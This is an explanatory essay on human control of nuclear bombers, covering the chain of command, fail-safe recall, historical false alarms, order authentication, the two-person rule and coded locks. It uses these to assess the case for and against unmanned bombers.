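# Human control of nuclear bombers and the case against unmanned ones

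## Nuclear bombers and the people in the chain of command

A nuclear bomber is a long-range aircraft that its air force has certified to carry nuclear bombs or nuclear cruise missiles. One view is that any nuclear strike from such an aircraft should happen at a pace people can follow, on an order whose authority somebody has checked, and with a crew aboard. The first two conditions can be met without the third, because officers at a ground station could fly an uncrewed bomber at the same speed as a crewed one and check every order just as carefully. Whether the crew's absence matters depends on what a crew does, which in turn depends on how an order to use nuclear weapons gets from a president to an aircraft.

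### Bombers beside missiles and submarines

Bombers are the oldest means of delivering nuclear weapons and the only one used in war. American B-29s dropped the bombs on Japan in August 1945, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* recounts. Russia and the United States both still have nuclear bombers. The American fleet includes 76 B-52Hs, though 30 of them can carry only conventional weapons, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. That restriction helped the country comply with New START, the arms treaty with Russia that expired in February 2026, and the Air Force has said it is ready to remove the restriction. The stealthy B-2 also carries nuclear weapons. Its successor, the B-21 Raider, should reach its first base in South Dakota in 2027, and Cook (2026), in *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes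 major weapons milestone*, reports that the Air Force plans to buy at least 100. The B-21 will carry the B61-12 gravity bomb and a new nuclear cruise missile. The B-21's makers designed it to fly with or without a crew, but the Air Force confirmed in July 2026 that it will have two pilots, as D'Urso (2026) reported in *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider*.

Bombers take longer than missiles to carry out a nuclear strike. Crews could launch the 400 Minuteman III missiles in American silos as little as two minutes after receiving an order, and submarines could launch theirs after about fifteen, according to estimates that Knight-Boyle (2025) collected in *All the King's Weapons* for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile after launch. A bomber that is not already on alert first needs its weapons loaded, which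 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates would take hours or days in Russia, and then has to fly to its target.

That slowness is useful in a crisis because a government can send a bomber toward an enemy before deciding whether to attack. Under the rule of positive control, the aircraft turns back unless it receives a valid order to go on. A government cannot send out a missile and bring it back in this way. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2015), a statement of doctrine, lists survivability as the strength of submarine missiles, quick response as the strength of silo missiles, and flexibility and the ability to send a visible signal in a crisis as the strengths of bombers. In March 2013, after North Korea threatened preemptive nuclear strikes, the United States flew B-52s and then two B-2s over South Korea, and countries in the region could see them arrive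 and leave.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, distinguish launch platforms from delivery vehicles. The launch platform is the bomber, submarine or silo. The delivery vehicle is the bomb, missile or torpedo that carries the warhead from there to the target, and it does not come back. Launch platforms have had people in them or at their controls, but delivery vehicles have long flown without people. A Minuteman missile, for example, navigates by itself after it leaves the silo.

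Somebody has decided to attack before a nuclear missile leaves its silo, whereas an aircraft can take off and patrol with that decision still open. This difference matters because discussions of unmanned bombers soon meet the objection that nuclear missiles are already unmanned. An unmanned bomber is a launch platform with nobody aboard, and it could spend many hours in the air with live weapons while the decision to attack was still open. The distinction between launch platforms and delivery vehicles is less clear if a delivery vehicle can loiter and wait for permission to strike. Horowitz and colleagues note that launching such a vehicle would not necessarily mean that an attack was under way.

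### From warning to weapon release

American planners built their system chiefly for the case in which the military alerts the president to a possible attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars then track the missiles, so officers can compare two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. The data go to NORAD, the joint U.S.-Canadian warning command in Colorado; to U.S. Strategic Command, or STRATCOM, which runs nuclear operations from Omaha; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The officers on duty bring increasingly senior people into a conference call, and bring in the president if the threat looks real enough.

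Advisers then describe the attack, and the STRATCOM commander would probably go through the strike options, which planners and lawyers have prepared in advance. The president can choose one, ask for something else or do nothing. Before giving an order, the president proves his or her identity to the command center with a code from a personal card. The center turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted text that contains the chosen plan, the time and the codes crews need, and broadcasts it. According to Knight-Boyle, this last step could take one minute. If the command centers on the ground are out of action, an airborne command post can send the message to the bombers.

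Crews who receive an order to use nuclear weapons first authenticate it, checking that it is genuine and comes from someone entitled to give it. Missile crews then turn their keys, while a bomber crew flies on to the planned point and drops a bomb or launches a cruise missile.

On paper, the order goes from the president through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the combatant commanders, and then to the forces that hold the weapons. The 2015 doctrine placed nuclear bombers in a separate task force under STRATCOM, whose commander kept operational control of them at all times. In most military operations, lower-ranking officers adjust a plan as events unfold, but the U.S. Air Force told its nuclear commanders that they had very little freedom to do so.

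Missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Some analysts estimate that detection, conferring and transmission would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. The pressure to launch quickly is greatest for the silo missiles, because an incoming attack might destroy them on the ground. Bombers reduce this pressure because they can leave their bases early in a crisis. A president who knows that the bombers are safe in the air and the submarines are safe at sea can wait to see whether the warning was true.

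The chain can also start with a president who contacts the command center unprompted. The steps are the same, but there is no deadline. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that he would have begun by asking why he was having the conversation, and whether the circumstances were extreme and vital interests were at stake.

### One person decides

Kehler could have asked his questions, but only the president can order the use of U.S. nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. The National Security Council wrote it into policy in 1948, in a paper called NSC-30, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. It rests mostly on policy and custom, and the usual legal argument for it is the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The president can ask for advice and ignore it. No second official has to agree to the order, and neither Congress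 nor the military can overrule it.

The law of armed conflict requires a nuclear strike to meet the tests of necessity, proportionality and distinction between military and civilian targets. Service members must obey legal orders from a competent authority and refuse illegal ones. How much these rules restrain a president in practice is open to doubt. The Congressional Research Service expects questions about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Those questions would also come up near the top of the chain of command, among people who know what the president wants and why.

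### What the crew does

A "human in the loop" can mean someone who decides to use a nuclear weapon, someone who verifies the order, or someone who carries it out. In the United States, the president makes the decision. The command center checks that it is talking to the president, and the bomber crew checks that the message it receives is authentic. The crew then carries out the order.

A bomber crew verifies and carries out orders but has no share in the decision, so having a crew aboard is no safeguard against a reckless president whose orders are valid. Authentication does not test whether an order is wise, and an order based on a false warning would still be authentic and pass every check the crew can make. The crew members have the same legal duty as anyone else to refuse an illegal order, but they would have little to judge it by, because they receive only a plan, a time and a set of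 codes.

The bomber crew has physical control of the weapon. A president's order has no effect on a bomber's target until the people in that aircraft act, and nobody else can act for them. Silo crews have less power to prevent a launch. Five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles could still be launched if six of the ten officers refused.

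Former Soviet officers have described a nuclear launch system called Perimeter, though they disagree about how automatic it was and some doubt that it ever entered service. Once its operators had switched it on in a crisis, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and received no order to halt, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. There would still have been a "human in the loop", but the decision to launch would have moved from the country's leaders to the officers on shift.

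### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system cannot take a given step until a person acts. A human is on the loop when the system takes the step by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when nobody is watching or nobody can intervene. Horowitz and colleagues use "supervised autonomy" for a system that operates while a person watches and "full autonomy" for one that runs unsupervised for a period.

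The labels make sense only when applied to a particular step. On a B-52, the crew is in the loop for releasing a cruise missile, may be only on the loop while the autopilot holds a course, and is out of the loop once the missile is flying itself to the target. The designers of an unmanned bomber could require an officer on the ground to authenticate the order and send the release command, and that officer would be in the loop for weapon release by any ordinary definition. However, the officer would depend on a radio or satellite link that a crew in the cockpit does not need in order to act. Anyone arguing for a crew therefore has to show that being aboard adds something to being in the loop. General Robin Rand, who then led Air Force Global Strike Command, conflated the two in 2016 when he said "I like the man in the loop" to explain why he wanted the B-21 to be manned.

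### Always and never

Designers of these arrangements face the always-never dilemma, in which the weapons must always work when a valid order comes and never work without one. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear accidents and near misses in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), concluded that it is "impossible" for an organization to fully meet both demands (quoted by Horowitz and colleagues).

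An example with invented numbers shows why the demands conflict. Suppose one officer would act on a false order once in 100 times, and would fail to act on a real one equally often. If two officers must agree, and their mistakes are independent, a false order gets through only once in 10,000 times. But a real order fails if either officer fails, which happens almost twice in 100 times. Letting either officer act alone reverses the two figures. The two-person rule, which bars anyone from being alone where a single person could misuse a nuclear weapon, therefore makes misuse less likely but makes a real order more likely to fail.

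Adding people can ease this trade-off. Suppose each of the five silo crews, as a whole, has the same error rates as the lone officer, and any two crews can launch. A false order then succeeds about once in 1,000 times, and a real one fails about once in 20 million. Both rates are lower than the lone officer's, but the calculation depends heavily on the crews making errors independently. If the same convincing false order reaches all five, they may well all make the same mistake, and the voting then gives no protection. A bomber has only one crew, and no other crew can take over if it fails or refuses. Its weapons then stay on the aircraft, which is good for "never" but bad for "always".

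Removing the crew affects both sides of this balance, and analysts disagree on which way. The best-known case for keeping a crew is *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016), by the defense analyst Alexander Velez-Green, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Rand also favored keeping a crew. Horowitz and colleagues warn that unmanned launch platforms would weaken nuclear surety, the U.S. military's term for keeping the weapons safe, secure and under authorized control. They also give reasons why a state might want such aircraft, above all one that fears losing its nuclear forces to a first strike. Lieutenant General Anatoly Zhikharev, then the commander of Russia's long-range aviation, said in 2012 that the country was considering a "pilotless" nuclear bomber.

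## Launching bombers on warning and calling them back

Under positive control, hours can pass between a bomber's take-off and the decision to attack. Much of the case for handling nuclear weapons at a pace people can follow depends on those hours.

### The fail-safe point

The U.S. Air Force worked out the procedure in the late 1950s and called it "Fail Safe". Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the American bomber force at the time. Time's article *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, from the same period, described a sequence that began when unidentified shapes appeared on radar. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, or one of his deputies would choose among scores of war plans and send the order to some or all of about 70 bases. The alert crews would take off toward their targets by way of a fail-safe point, which differed from mission to mission. SAC expected to learn long before they got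 there whether the attack was real, and to call them back if it was not.

A crew that reached the point without further coded orders had to turn around. A crew that received an order to continue had to check it with its base, make sure neither the message nor the radio frequency was a decoy, and then wait for a second order confirming the first. Even after that, according to Time, SAC could reverse the order until the bombs fell.

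A bomber crew that has not yet accepted an order to attack returns home if it hears nothing, so a broken radio, a jammed frequency or a destroyed headquarters has the same effect as a decision not to attack. Once the crew has accepted the order, it is supposed to continue unless it receives a message to stop. Losing communications is therefore much safer before the crew accepts the order than afterward.

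The Air Force's chief of staff explained his reasons for launching bombers on warning in a top-secret 1958 paper, *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. He thought the bombers on alert were too vulnerable, because warning would be short, decisions would be slow and nobody had the authority to launch them in time. He expected missiles to make this worse, because they would leave less time and the radars meant to detect them would sometimes pick up false targets. He did not want to launch American missiles on such a warning, since nobody could turn them back, but he believed that bombers could take off "without the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. He had therefore told SAC's commander on 1 March 1958 to launch the alert force automatically in a defense emergency. The memorandum informed the Joint Chiefs of this instruction without asking for their approval.

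The chief of staff wanted positive control because it allowed him to launch bombers sooner, although it now looks like a restraint on nuclear war. An early take-off was tolerable because the bombers would turn back unless they received the "go" word. In tests, 95% of the aircraft had received it, so in a real war about one bomber in twenty would have turned back from an attack that the president had ordered. The chief of staff expected better radios to prevent most of these failures.

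The U.S. Air Force's 2015 doctrine uses "positive control" more broadly, to mean the whole system by which a president's order reaches the forces and they confirm it is valid. The narrower meaning is the relevant one for recall.

### Alert on the ground and in the air

Only bombers kept ready can take off on warning. SAC began keeping some bombers on ground alert on 1 October 1957, with weapons loaded and crews close enough to take off within 15 minutes, according to its own history of alert operations (Strategic Air Command, 1991). In the first year, 11% of its 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers were on alert. The share reached a third in 1960 and half in July 1961.

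Fifteen minutes might still be too long against a missile fired from a submarine near the coast, so SAC also developed airborne alert, which kept some armed bombers in the air at all times. The first test, called Head Start, ran from September to December 1958 at Loring Air Force Base in Maine. Burr (2010), introducing Air Force films for the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes how it worked. B-52s flew a fixed route over Canada and Greenland and refueled in the air at set places. SAC headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages that needed no reply, and they stayed on their route unless they received a different kind of message committing them to combat. President Eisenhower did not let the aircraft carry nuclear weapons until about a month into the test.

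A second test in 1959 kept five B-52s in the air around the clock, supported by ten tankers, and each crew flew for 24 hours. By 1961 SAC had flown more than 6,000 such sorties, and that January it got permission to announce them if it called them "airborne indoctrination training". During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the training became a full airborne alert. SAC ended the flights in 1968, soon after a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland. SAC's historians also cite the cost, and note that silo missiles had by then taken over much of the job of surviving a surprise attack.

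SAC kept bombers on ground alert until 28 September 1991, and they have not returned to constant alert since. *America's Strategic Deterrent* (Peters, 2026), a chapter in the Heritage Foundation's annual review of U.S. military strength, describes American nuclear bombers as "de-alerted" but ready to respond to a crisis. They normally carry no nuclear weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024). The weapons are stored at the bomber bases, where crews could load them quickly. UNDEF's *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, an Argentine summary of the Bulletin's newer estimates, lists about 300 warheads at those bases.

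Chilton (2024), a retired general who led U.S. Strategic Command from 2007 to 2011, estimates that a president could have the B-52s back on alert with some 400 nuclear cruise missiles within days. Since 2009, crews have held exercises in which they load weapons, scramble and fly simulated nuclear missions. But in 2026 the bombers would have to be put on alert before they could launch on warning, as they already were in 1958, and a surprise attack would leave no time for that.

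### Nine hours against thirty minutes

A loaded bomber flying at 850 km/h would take about 9 hours 25 minutes to reach a target 8,000 km away. An intercontinental missile covers a similar distance in about 30 minutes.

How long a recall can prevent an attack depends on the weapon, because recalling a bomber does not stop a missile it has already released. A bomber must fly almost to the target to drop gravity bombs, but it can release a cruise missile much earlier. In 2013, South Korea's defense ministry put the range of the B-52's missiles at up to 3,000 km, in remarks that the U.S. Air Force reprinted in its doctrine. At that range, the crew could release the missile after flying 5,000 km, or 5 hours 53 minutes. The table also assumes a fail-safe point halfway to the target, but actual fail-safe points vary, and the Air Force does not publish them.

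| Time after take-off | Distance flown | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 h 30 min | 425 km | A missile launched when the bomber took off has hit its target |
| 4 h 42 min | 4,000 km | The bomber turns back unless it has a valid order to go on |
| 5 h 53 min | 5,000 km | A crew with an order to attack could release a cruise missile, which ends recall |
| 9 h 25 min | 8,000 km | A crew with gravity bombs reaches the target, and recall ends |

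A government therefore has about six to nine and a half hours to change its mind. With the fail-safe point halfway, it has more than four and a half hours before it must decide whether to attack.

The first row of the table matters most for false alarms. If a warning of incoming missiles is true, the missiles land within about half an hour, by which time the bomber has flown only 425 km. If nothing has landed by then, the warning was almost certainly wrong, and the bomber is still more than four hours from its fail-safe point. A president deciding whether to launch silo missiles on warning has to act before knowing whether the warning is true.

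Crews can also wait in the air for a limited time. A B-52 can fly 8,800 miles, or about 14,160 km, without refueling, according to the Congressional Research Service. Flying 8,000 km to the target leaves about 6,160 km for waiting and for reaching somewhere to land. Three hours of circling at 850 km/h would use 2,550 km of that. Tankers can extend the wait, but the bomber then depends on them, and the crew gets tired.

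### Three alarms

People had to catch false warnings on several occasions when nuclear-armed aircraft were getting ready to fly.

The first of these involved interceptors, the fighters that defended North America against Soviet bombers. Scott Sagan describes it in *The Limits of Safety*. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the klaxon that ordered pilots to take off. The pilots ran to F-106s armed with nuclear air-to-air rockets. They knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they believed war had started. Someone at the base checked with Duluth and learned of the mistake, but the aircraft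 were already moving. An officer drove a car onto the runway, flashing its lights, to stop them, only minutes after the first alarm.

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training scenario that had got into the live warning system. Missile crews went to a higher state of alert and bomber crews prepared to take off. About ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and concluded after about six minutes that there was no attack.

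The bombers came closer to flying on 3 June 1980. SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines and then, within seconds, many more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. But NORAD's sensors showed no attack, and the numbers on the displays kept changing and differed between command posts. The officers in charge decided within minutes that the warning was false, and the crews shut down their engines. A cheap computer chip had failed and was putting random digits into messages where there should have been zeros. The same fault caused another false warning three days later.

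Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, recounts in his memoirs how one of these alarms reached the White House. An aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates attributes the alarm to the training data of 1979, although the time of the call fits the June 1980 alarm better.

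In all these cases, someone compared the alarm with a second source that did not share its fault. The officer at Volk Field could telephone Duluth, and the officers of 1979 and 1980 could check the sensors directly. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a satellite warning false in 1983, had much less evidence.

### The argument for human speed

Warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening. People can usually discover the mistake if they have time to look at independent evidence, talk to one another and ask whether an attack makes sense. A procedure that runs automatically from the warning to the next step takes away that time, and if the next step is irreversible, people discover the mistake too late. By this argument, no irreversible step should follow a warning before people have had time to question it.

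Volk Field is a small example of how automation can remove the chance to question an alarm before acting on it. If the alarm from Duluth had first gone to a duty officer, he could have asked what kind of alarm it was before waking the pilots. Instead, a circuit turned a report of an intruder into an order to take off, and nobody questioned it until the aircraft were on their way to the runway. There was still time to stop them, because they had not taken off and could have been called back if they had.

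But the alarms support the argument only in part. People identified each one as false within minutes, without needing the nine hours that a bomber gives, and the bombers of 1979 and 1980 never left the ground. The alarms do show how little time missiles allow. The six minutes of November 1979 would have used up more than half of the ten minutes or less that analysts estimate a president would have to decide on a launch. A fault that took a quarter of an hour to trace would have lasted past the deadline for that decision but used little of the time available for the bombers. The extra hours would be more useful if the sensors worked but a government misread its opponent's intentions.

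Some automation gives people more time to think. A computer that compares satellite and radar data in a second leaves more minutes to discuss the result. The U.S. Air Force wants its command and communications systems to give civilian leaders the "maximum possible decision time", and faster machines help with that. The argument that automation shortens the time for thought is therefore strong against machines that commit a country to an action but weak against machines that collect evidence, unless people come to trust that evidence too readily.

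### Pressure to launch early

Bombers give a president time only if they can take off before an attack destroys them. American nuclear bombers are at three main bases, with B-52s in Louisiana and North Dakota and B-2s in Missouri. Peters warns that if the United States gave up its silo missiles, an enemy could be tempted to destroy the bombers and the submarines in port with relatively few weapons. The silos make such an attack much larger and harder to plan, but they do not protect the bombers.

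The commander of a vulnerable force has a reason to launch it at the first warning, as the chief of staff had arranged in 1958. SAC also spread its aircraft across more airfields, which gave an enemy more targets and let the whole force take off faster. Because the weapons are now in storage, the pressure to act would come earlier in a crisis. To keep the bombers safe, a president would have to order them loaded and dispersed days before knowing whether they were needed, and an opponent would probably notice.

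It is hard to predict how an opponent would interpret such a launch, because a bomber that will turn back at its fail-safe point looks the same as an attacking one until it turns. Time reported that in the late 1950s SAC's own crews did not know when they scrambled whether they were flying a test or going to war. A Soviet radar operator could hardly have known better. The Soviet government complained publicly about these flights, but Time dismissed the complaints as propaganda because no bomber had ever reached its fail-safe point in response to an unidentified radar blip. That answered the charge that SAC had nearly attacked by accident, but it did not address the possibility that the Soviet Union might see the bombers coming and launch its own.

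The crises over Suez and Hungary in 1956 show how badly each side could misread the other's bombers. *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (Maloney, 2026) reconstructs them from newly declassified records. In August, the Soviet Union moved 60 medium bombers and 35 light ones to bases in Hungary, Poland and East Germany. All were types that could carry nuclear weapons, but American intelligence generally could not tell the nuclear versions from the conventional ones, which looked the same from outside. The move might have been a threat to Britain and France over Suez, a show of force to restless allies in Eastern Europe or a warning to NATO. In October, Soviet commanders withdrew a division of light bombers from East Germany, and the CIA interpreted this as part of a reorganization for nuclear warfare. Maloney suggests that the commanders may instead have wanted the aircraft out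 of the way in case East Germans revolted.

The United States then sent 72 B-47 bombers on an operation in the Arctic, half of them carrying nuclear weapons. Maloney argues that American and Soviet nuclear forces helped resolve the crisis, and Time reported that the flights were meant to appear on Soviet radar. If both are right, the signal may have worked, but it depended on Soviet officers recognizing the flights as a show of strength when they could have been the start of an attack. The government that launches the bombers knows it can recall them, but the other side has to rely on its assurances.

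### When the message does not arrive

Recall also depends on radio. According to Strategic Air Command (SAC), Power liked to say, "Without communications, all I command is my desk." From February 1961, SAC kept a command post in the air at all times, with a general aboard who could take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters in Nebraska.

Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, told Congress in April 2026 that the bomber force is "uniquely recallable" (Gebara, 2026, *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). Recalling bombers relies on the American nuclear command and communications network. According to the same testimony, this network has more than 150 systems, and the Air Force manages about three quarters of them. In 2025 the military finished moving from a satellite network designed in the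 1980s to a newer one. Gebara said the Air Force is adding defenses against cyberattacks on the new digital equipment.

A failure of this network matters mainly after bombers have received an attack order, because without one they turn back at the fail-safe point anyway. A president might order an attack, learn an hour later that the reason for it was false, and find that the recall message cannot reach some of the aircraft. The recall is most likely to fail in a war, when the enemy is already jamming radios and hitting command posts. Even in peacetime tests, some crews missed their messages, and the success rate in 1958 was 95%. If a recall reached the same share of a force of 40 bombers, two would continue toward their targets.

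A government can reduce this danger by giving the attack order as late as possible, or by requiring a second confirmation near the target, so that bombers again turn back if they hear nothing. Either measure makes it easier for an enemy to stop a real attack by jamming, so the choice is another form of the always-never dilemma.

### The aircraft or the crew

The nine hours come from the distance and the speed of a subsonic aircraft, not from the crew. Designers could also program an unmanned bomber with the return rule that the crews of 1958 learned in their briefings, and give it the same recall signal. The argument for human speed is therefore a good argument for slow aircraft that return by default and for keeping people in charge of the order to attack, but it does not by itself show that a bomber needs a pilot.

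In some ways an unmanned bomber might follow the rule better. Donald Clawson, who flew B-52s on airborne alert, wrote in a memoir cited by Burr that no electronic lock on the aircraft prevented a crew from arming and dropping its weapons, and that the country relied totally on the crews' integrity. An unmanned bomber would have no crew aboard to disobey orders, although its software could contain errors that nobody finds until a crisis. Crew fatigue would not limit it either, so with enough tankers it could circle for longer than the 24 hours that SAC's crews flew. That could give a president more time, but it could also keep more live weapons in the air for longer.

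Crews can respond to situations that a procedure's designers did not foresee, though this contribution is harder to see in a timetable. At Volk Field, an officer stopped nuclear-armed fighters by driving a car onto the runway, which nobody had planned. The officer could count on the pilots to see the headlights, understand that something was wrong and brake, even though the klaxon had sounded for takeoff. Stopping an unmanned aircraft would have required a working stop command and someone in the right place with the authority to send it.

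## Checking the order and the two-person rule

A bomber crew has to know whether to believe a message before it turns back, flies on or attacks. Authentication establishes that an order is genuine, comes from someone entitled to give it, and applies to the force that received it. The last check is needed because an order to one group of bombers gives the others no authority to act. In general terms, the sender and the crews hold matching secret codes in advance, and each crew compares the codes in a message with its own.

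A match proves only that the sender had the right codes. The crew infers that the sender was entitled to use them, which is safe only if no unauthorized person can get them. In *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, Burr (2014) cites a warning from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, that two members of a missile crew could have composed a complete and authentic launch order, which could then have gone out to the entire missile force. Every crew that received it would have checked it correctly and then obeyed two people who had no right to give it.

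A valid code also does not show that an order is wise or lawful. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) instructs equipment designers to treat target data as valid once it arrives through national command channels, and to make the weapon system protect it from then on. This guards against someone altering the data on its way to the weapon, but it does not stop a president from choosing an unlawful target.

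The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024) make the check compulsory and apply in both war and peace. Commanders may depart from most of the rules in an emergency, but even then nobody may use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. A crew in trouble may jettison its weapons unarmed.

The U.S. military once took a more relaxed view. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records a 1961 briefing for Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. Marvin Stern, a Defense Department official, explained that a few enemy weapons could destroy the headquarters that would send the order to attack. The military was not worried, because it expected aircraft commanders, as loyal Americans, to realize that a war was on and attack without the order. Stern worried that if a nuclear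 weapon exploded by accident at the airfield beside SAC's headquarters in Omaha, a bomber commander on alert at Lincoln, 40 miles away, might see the mushroom cloud and conclude that the war had started.

### The second person

The two-person rule is meant to deal with two risks that authentication does not prevent, a crew member deciding to act without an order and one making a mistake while handling a weapon. In the current Air Force text, the rule's purpose is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do something incorrect or unauthorized to a nuclear weapon, a nuclear weapon system or a critical component. In an earlier version, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the purpose was to make sure that a lone individual "cannot" do so. The newer wording is more realistic, since a second person makes misuse harder but not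 impossible.

Stern gave Acheson an example of the acts the two-person rule is meant to prevent, which he blamed on "idiots and super patriots". At a depot in Seneca, New York, a serviceman had screwed two parts of a warhead together and closed all its circuits. Stern said the warhead would have exploded immediately if it had contained one more component. A colleague who understood what the serviceman was doing might have stopped him.

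The second person therefore has to be competent as well as present. The U.S. Air Force requires both members of a team to be certified under its personnel reliability program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons. Both must be trained in nuclear surety, be assigned to the task, and know the task well enough to notice promptly when something is wrong. Anyone who sees a wrong act must immediately try to stop it. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, nor can a guard at the entrance and someone inside.

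The Air Force calls the areas where the two-person rule applies "no-lone zones". A violation occurs once a lone person there has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person did nothing. Losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if the colleague could not have reached anything important. The Air Force gives the example of someone who uses a lavatory inside the zone while two others keep watch.

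### Handling and flying a loaded bomber

The bomber rules, which cover the B-2A and the B-52H, require at least two authorized people for any operation involving a nuclear weapon, unless a specific rule makes an exception. Once the weapons are loaded, at least two qualified aircrew must be present to start or run the engines. Two qualified people must sit in the cockpit while a vehicle tows the bomber, and at least two aircrew must be aboard while it taxis. Units may not train on a loaded bomber, although they can use real weapons in exercises if a senior commander approves. Units also may not put nuclear and conventional weapons on the same aircraft.

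The cockpit switches that unlock and prepare the weapons stay off, under covers that ground crews have wired shut and sealed. A broken seal shows that someone may have used the switches. The B-2 has separate consent panels for the pilot and the mission commander, which suggests that neither can release a weapon alone.

The U.S. Air Force allows a bomber to fly with its weapons ready for a strike in three situations: when the appropriate authority directs the flight, when the crew has orders to launch for survival because an attack is imminent, or when the flight is part of an authorized deployment or dispersal. Launching for survival is the present-day equivalent of SAC's take-offs on warning. The weapons stay in a safe condition until the crew receives authority to prepare them, and the route must avoid populated areas as far as possible. After a recall, a crew with control of the weapons'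 coded locks must relock the weapons as soon as practical. A crew that expects to lose the aircraft must make the weapons safe and, if time and equipment allow, disable them.

Unlike the taxiing rules, these flight rules do not specify a number of crew. The general requirement for two people still applies, but the Air Force gives "alert fly" as an example of an operation that a specific rule may exempt from it. This makes little practical difference for today's bombers, because both types fly with at least two crew.

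### A lone sentry and the coded lock

The two-person rule fails if both people agree to break it, or if one overpowers the other. A lock on the weapon can prevent its use in either case. Iklé (1958) proposed such locks in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a study for RAND, a research organization that did much of its work for the Air Force. He also wanted wider use of sensors that would keep a warhead from firing unless they detected signs that its use was authorized.

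Conditions in Europe made the idea urgent. The United States had placed nuclear weapons there for its allies' forces to use in a war, but was supposed to keep custody of them until one began. In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected more than fifteen sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, to see how this worked.

Harold Agnew, a senior scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. At one base he saw a young American soldier guarding West German fighter-bombers armed with nuclear weapons. As Agnew recalled in a film that Burr describes, he asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The soldier was not sure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

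Agnew told this story many years later, but the record of Acheson's briefing describes a similar scene from the time. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, said that a fence surrounded two nuclear-armed F-84F fighter-bombers, which could take off within five minutes. One American serviceman was inside the fence, with four guards outside. An American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Wiesner thought it clear that the aircraft could leave with the weapons if the allies wanted them to. The serviceman was also alone with two nuclear weapons, which the two-person rule forbids.

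In a letter to Kennedy on 15 February 1961, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned that a "fictional" system of custody risked the unauthorized use and accidental detonation of nuclear weapons. Requiring an American and an ally each to turn a key did not rule out unauthorized use either. Stern mentioned a congressman who had found the American key hanging on the wall of a control room.

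The permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code, which higher command can withhold until it authorizes use. It was designed to make custody effective. People can have a weapon ready on an aircraft without being able to set it off. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had asked Agnew and the physicist John Foster to look into such devices in 1960, and it recommended them to Kennedy after the inspection.

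Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to install the locks, according to the National Security Archive. *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a 1965 newspaper report, suggests that he learned of the problem late. It describes an Atomic Energy Commission official asking him in late 1961 whether he realized that a Belgian pilot could start World War III. The official may well have asked this, but the committee had already warned Kennedy about custody that February.

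The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records Kennedy's decision in June 1962 to buy the devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces as well as those meant for allies. So distrust of allies cannot have been the only reason. Officials also wanted to prevent "a psychotic attempt to fire one", in words quoted by the National Security Archive, and an American could attempt that as easily as anyone else.

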